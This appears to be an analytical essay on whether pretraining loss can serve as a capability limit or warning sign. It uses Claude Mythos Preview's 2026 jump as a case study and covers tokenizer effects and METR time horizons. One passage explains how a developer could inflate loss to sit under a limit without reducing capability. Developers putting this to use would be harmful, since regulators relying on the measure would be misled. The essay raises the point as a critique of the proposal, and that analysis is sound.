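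These figures are evidence against Pachocki's view that surprising capabilities come mainly from better compression, at least for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared. Developers were then using more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before answering. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of either change. One measure, from a coding test that gives models few attempts and no outside tools, did not accelerate.

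The missing part may amount to about half of all progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on Epoch AI's index still rose over time, 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether perplexity was measured on code or on web text. Ivanov doesn't know whether it holds for the leading closed models.

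Besides missing these gains, loss has two other drawbacks as the basis for a limit, according to Kaplan. One is that developers can shift it by changing how they train a model or format the test. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z.

A less obvious change could be large enough. Suppose a developer trained a model to give a one-in-a-million probability to some harmless kind of token that makes up 1% of the test. Each such token would add 13.8 to the sum, instead of perhaps 0.8, so the average loss would rise by 0.13. That would cancel most of a year's progress at the recent rate, with little effect on what the model can do.

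Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. That shift would also make pretraining loss a less reliable warning, because more of the gains would come from reinforcement learning, which the loss doesn't measure. Kaplan therefore wants to track several things together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

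### Tokens of different lengths

Companies can't directly compare their models' pretraining losses, because they divide text into tokens differently. Shorter tokens are usually easier to predict, so the loss per token is lower even if the model is no better at predicting the text as a whole.

Suppose one company's *tokenizer*, the program that divides up the text, cuts a 1,000-character file into 300 tokens, and another's cuts it into 250. If the models have losses of 0.80 and 0.96, both give the whole file a total loss of 240:

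300 × 0.80 = 250 × 0.96 = 240

The models predict the file equally well, but their losses per token differ by 0.16, which is slightly more than a year's progress at METR's faster rate.

This is a practical problem for common limits. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Several defenders of the proposal replied that adjusting for this isn't hard. In the example, dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives 0.24 per character for both models.

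Even after the adjustment, only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves are comparable, because the companies test their models on different code, and some code is more predictable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared test, but it would have to stay secret, since a model that has seen the text during training will predict it too well.

Tokenizers can also distort a single company's curve. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer produces longer tokens, an uncorrected chart would understate the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. This change can't explain the 2026 acceleration, which came much later.

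### How large was the Mythos Preview jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to selected partners because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. The previous leading Claude model, Opus 4.6, had come out two months earlier. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the gap between them, collects the main measurements:

| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
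|---|---|---|
| AECI, read off Anthropic's graph | About 153 | About 161 |
| METR time horizon, 50% success | About 12 hours | At least 16 hours |
| METR time horizon, 80% success | 1 hour 10 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |

The index had been rising by about 15.7 points a year, or 2.6 points every two months. It then rose by about 8 points in two months, which is roughly six months of progress at the old rate. The gain appears to be about 7 points in a later version of the graph. The "eight months" in the title comes from a steeper estimate of the new trend.

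Anthropic measured the change by fitting one straight line up to a chosen model and another after it, then dividing the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the model chosen. There is little evidence for the highest ratio, because it comes from choosing Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview is the only later model.

Anthropic describes the error bars on Mythos Preview's score as "quite large", mainly because few benchmarks are hard enough for it. For example, under the index's formula, a model at 160 should score 98.2% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a = 0.2, and a model at 165 should score 99.3%. A few unlucky answers could hide that five-point difference on the index. The result also depends on which benchmarks Anthropic included.

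To check for false alarms, Anthropic recalculated the index for each earlier release date, using only the data available then. This could show whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. It is the right kind of test, but the system card doesn't give the number of false alarms.

The jump is less clear in METR's *time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long human experts take) that a model completes at a given success rate. The 50% horizon had been doubling about every three months, and at that rate Opus 4.6's 12 hours would have grown to about 19 after two months. The actual estimate of "at least 16 hours" is therefore compatible with no jump at all. Its 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, which includes Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

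The reason is again a shortage of hard tests. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR also tested an early version of Mythos Preview, so the final version may have been better.

The 80% horizon depends on shorter tasks, and it does suggest a jump. It grew by a factor of 2.7, or about 1.4 doublings. By the essay's rough estimate, it had been doubling every three to four months, so this was four to six months of progress in about two months.

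The essay also shows that converting one measure into another is unreliable. Before METR published its figures, the author used the jump on the index to estimate a 50% horizon of 87 hours, well above the top of METR's interval.

The jump was easier to see in particular skills. Opus 4.6 turned security flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so far more often, although nearly all its successes relied on the same two flaws. The improvement was smaller on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software, where the score rose from 0.67 to 0.83.

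According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing that GPT-5.5 had about the same pretraining loss as the much older GPT-4.5. If both observations are right, the loss would have given no sign of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity skills.

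Later models don't settle whether Mythos Preview was a single step or the start of a faster trend. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was on the old trend. In June, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend but could not find an upper limit to its abilities. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph of the index with more Anthropic models. The data fitted a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a trend about 1.6 times as steep as before.

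By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that AI capabilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A forecast of a jump is hard to score if researchers can't measure the jump properly.

### Did anything announce it?

No published loss could have warned outsiders about Mythos Preview. OpenAI's curve appeared more than seven months after the model was announced and does not cover Anthropic's models. Anthropic's curve includes Mythos Preview (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), but Anthropic published it eight months after the announcement.

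The trend in the index did not predict the jump either. Extended from Opus 4.6, it pointed to a score of about 156 in April. Anthropic's slope ratio showed the acceleration only after Mythos Preview had been built and tested, so it was at best a nowcast. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* says that its author, who had written about the future pace of AI shortly before, "completely failed to anticipate this".

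The essay does quote something closer to a forecast from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that a new generation of "significantly more capable AIs" was in development, naming Mythos at Anthropic and a model called Spud at OpenAI. Greenblatt expected the gains to come largely from more or better pretraining. If Greenblatt wrote this before the announcement, the forecast was right about the direction, but it didn't specify how large the gain would be or which abilities would improve. Greenblatt also already knew the model existed, so this was hardly an independent prediction.

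Greenblatt guessed that training Mythos took about 10²⁷ operations, but the true figure isn't public. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December that people tend to overestimate the computation behind Claude models, and that most of those released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders who forecast jumps from computation may therefore be using a figure that is off by a factor of ten.

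Opus 4.6's two successful attacks on Firefox were a possible early sign, the kind of rare success that Hu and colleagues' method counts. But a forecast would have needed success rates from several models, and Anthropic made the task a regular test only afterwards.

Anthropic's engineers may have had more warning. They could measure the base model's loss before the later stages of training, and Kaplan's account suggests they would have used it to estimate the model's strength. Anthropic has not published any estimate made before the model was finished. It attributes the gains it can identify to human research but keeps the details confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of the jump came from pretraining.

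OpenAI's chart includes an internal model with a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2. Forecasters can now run a fairer test by writing down, before OpenAI releases the model, which abilities they expect it to have and which they don't.
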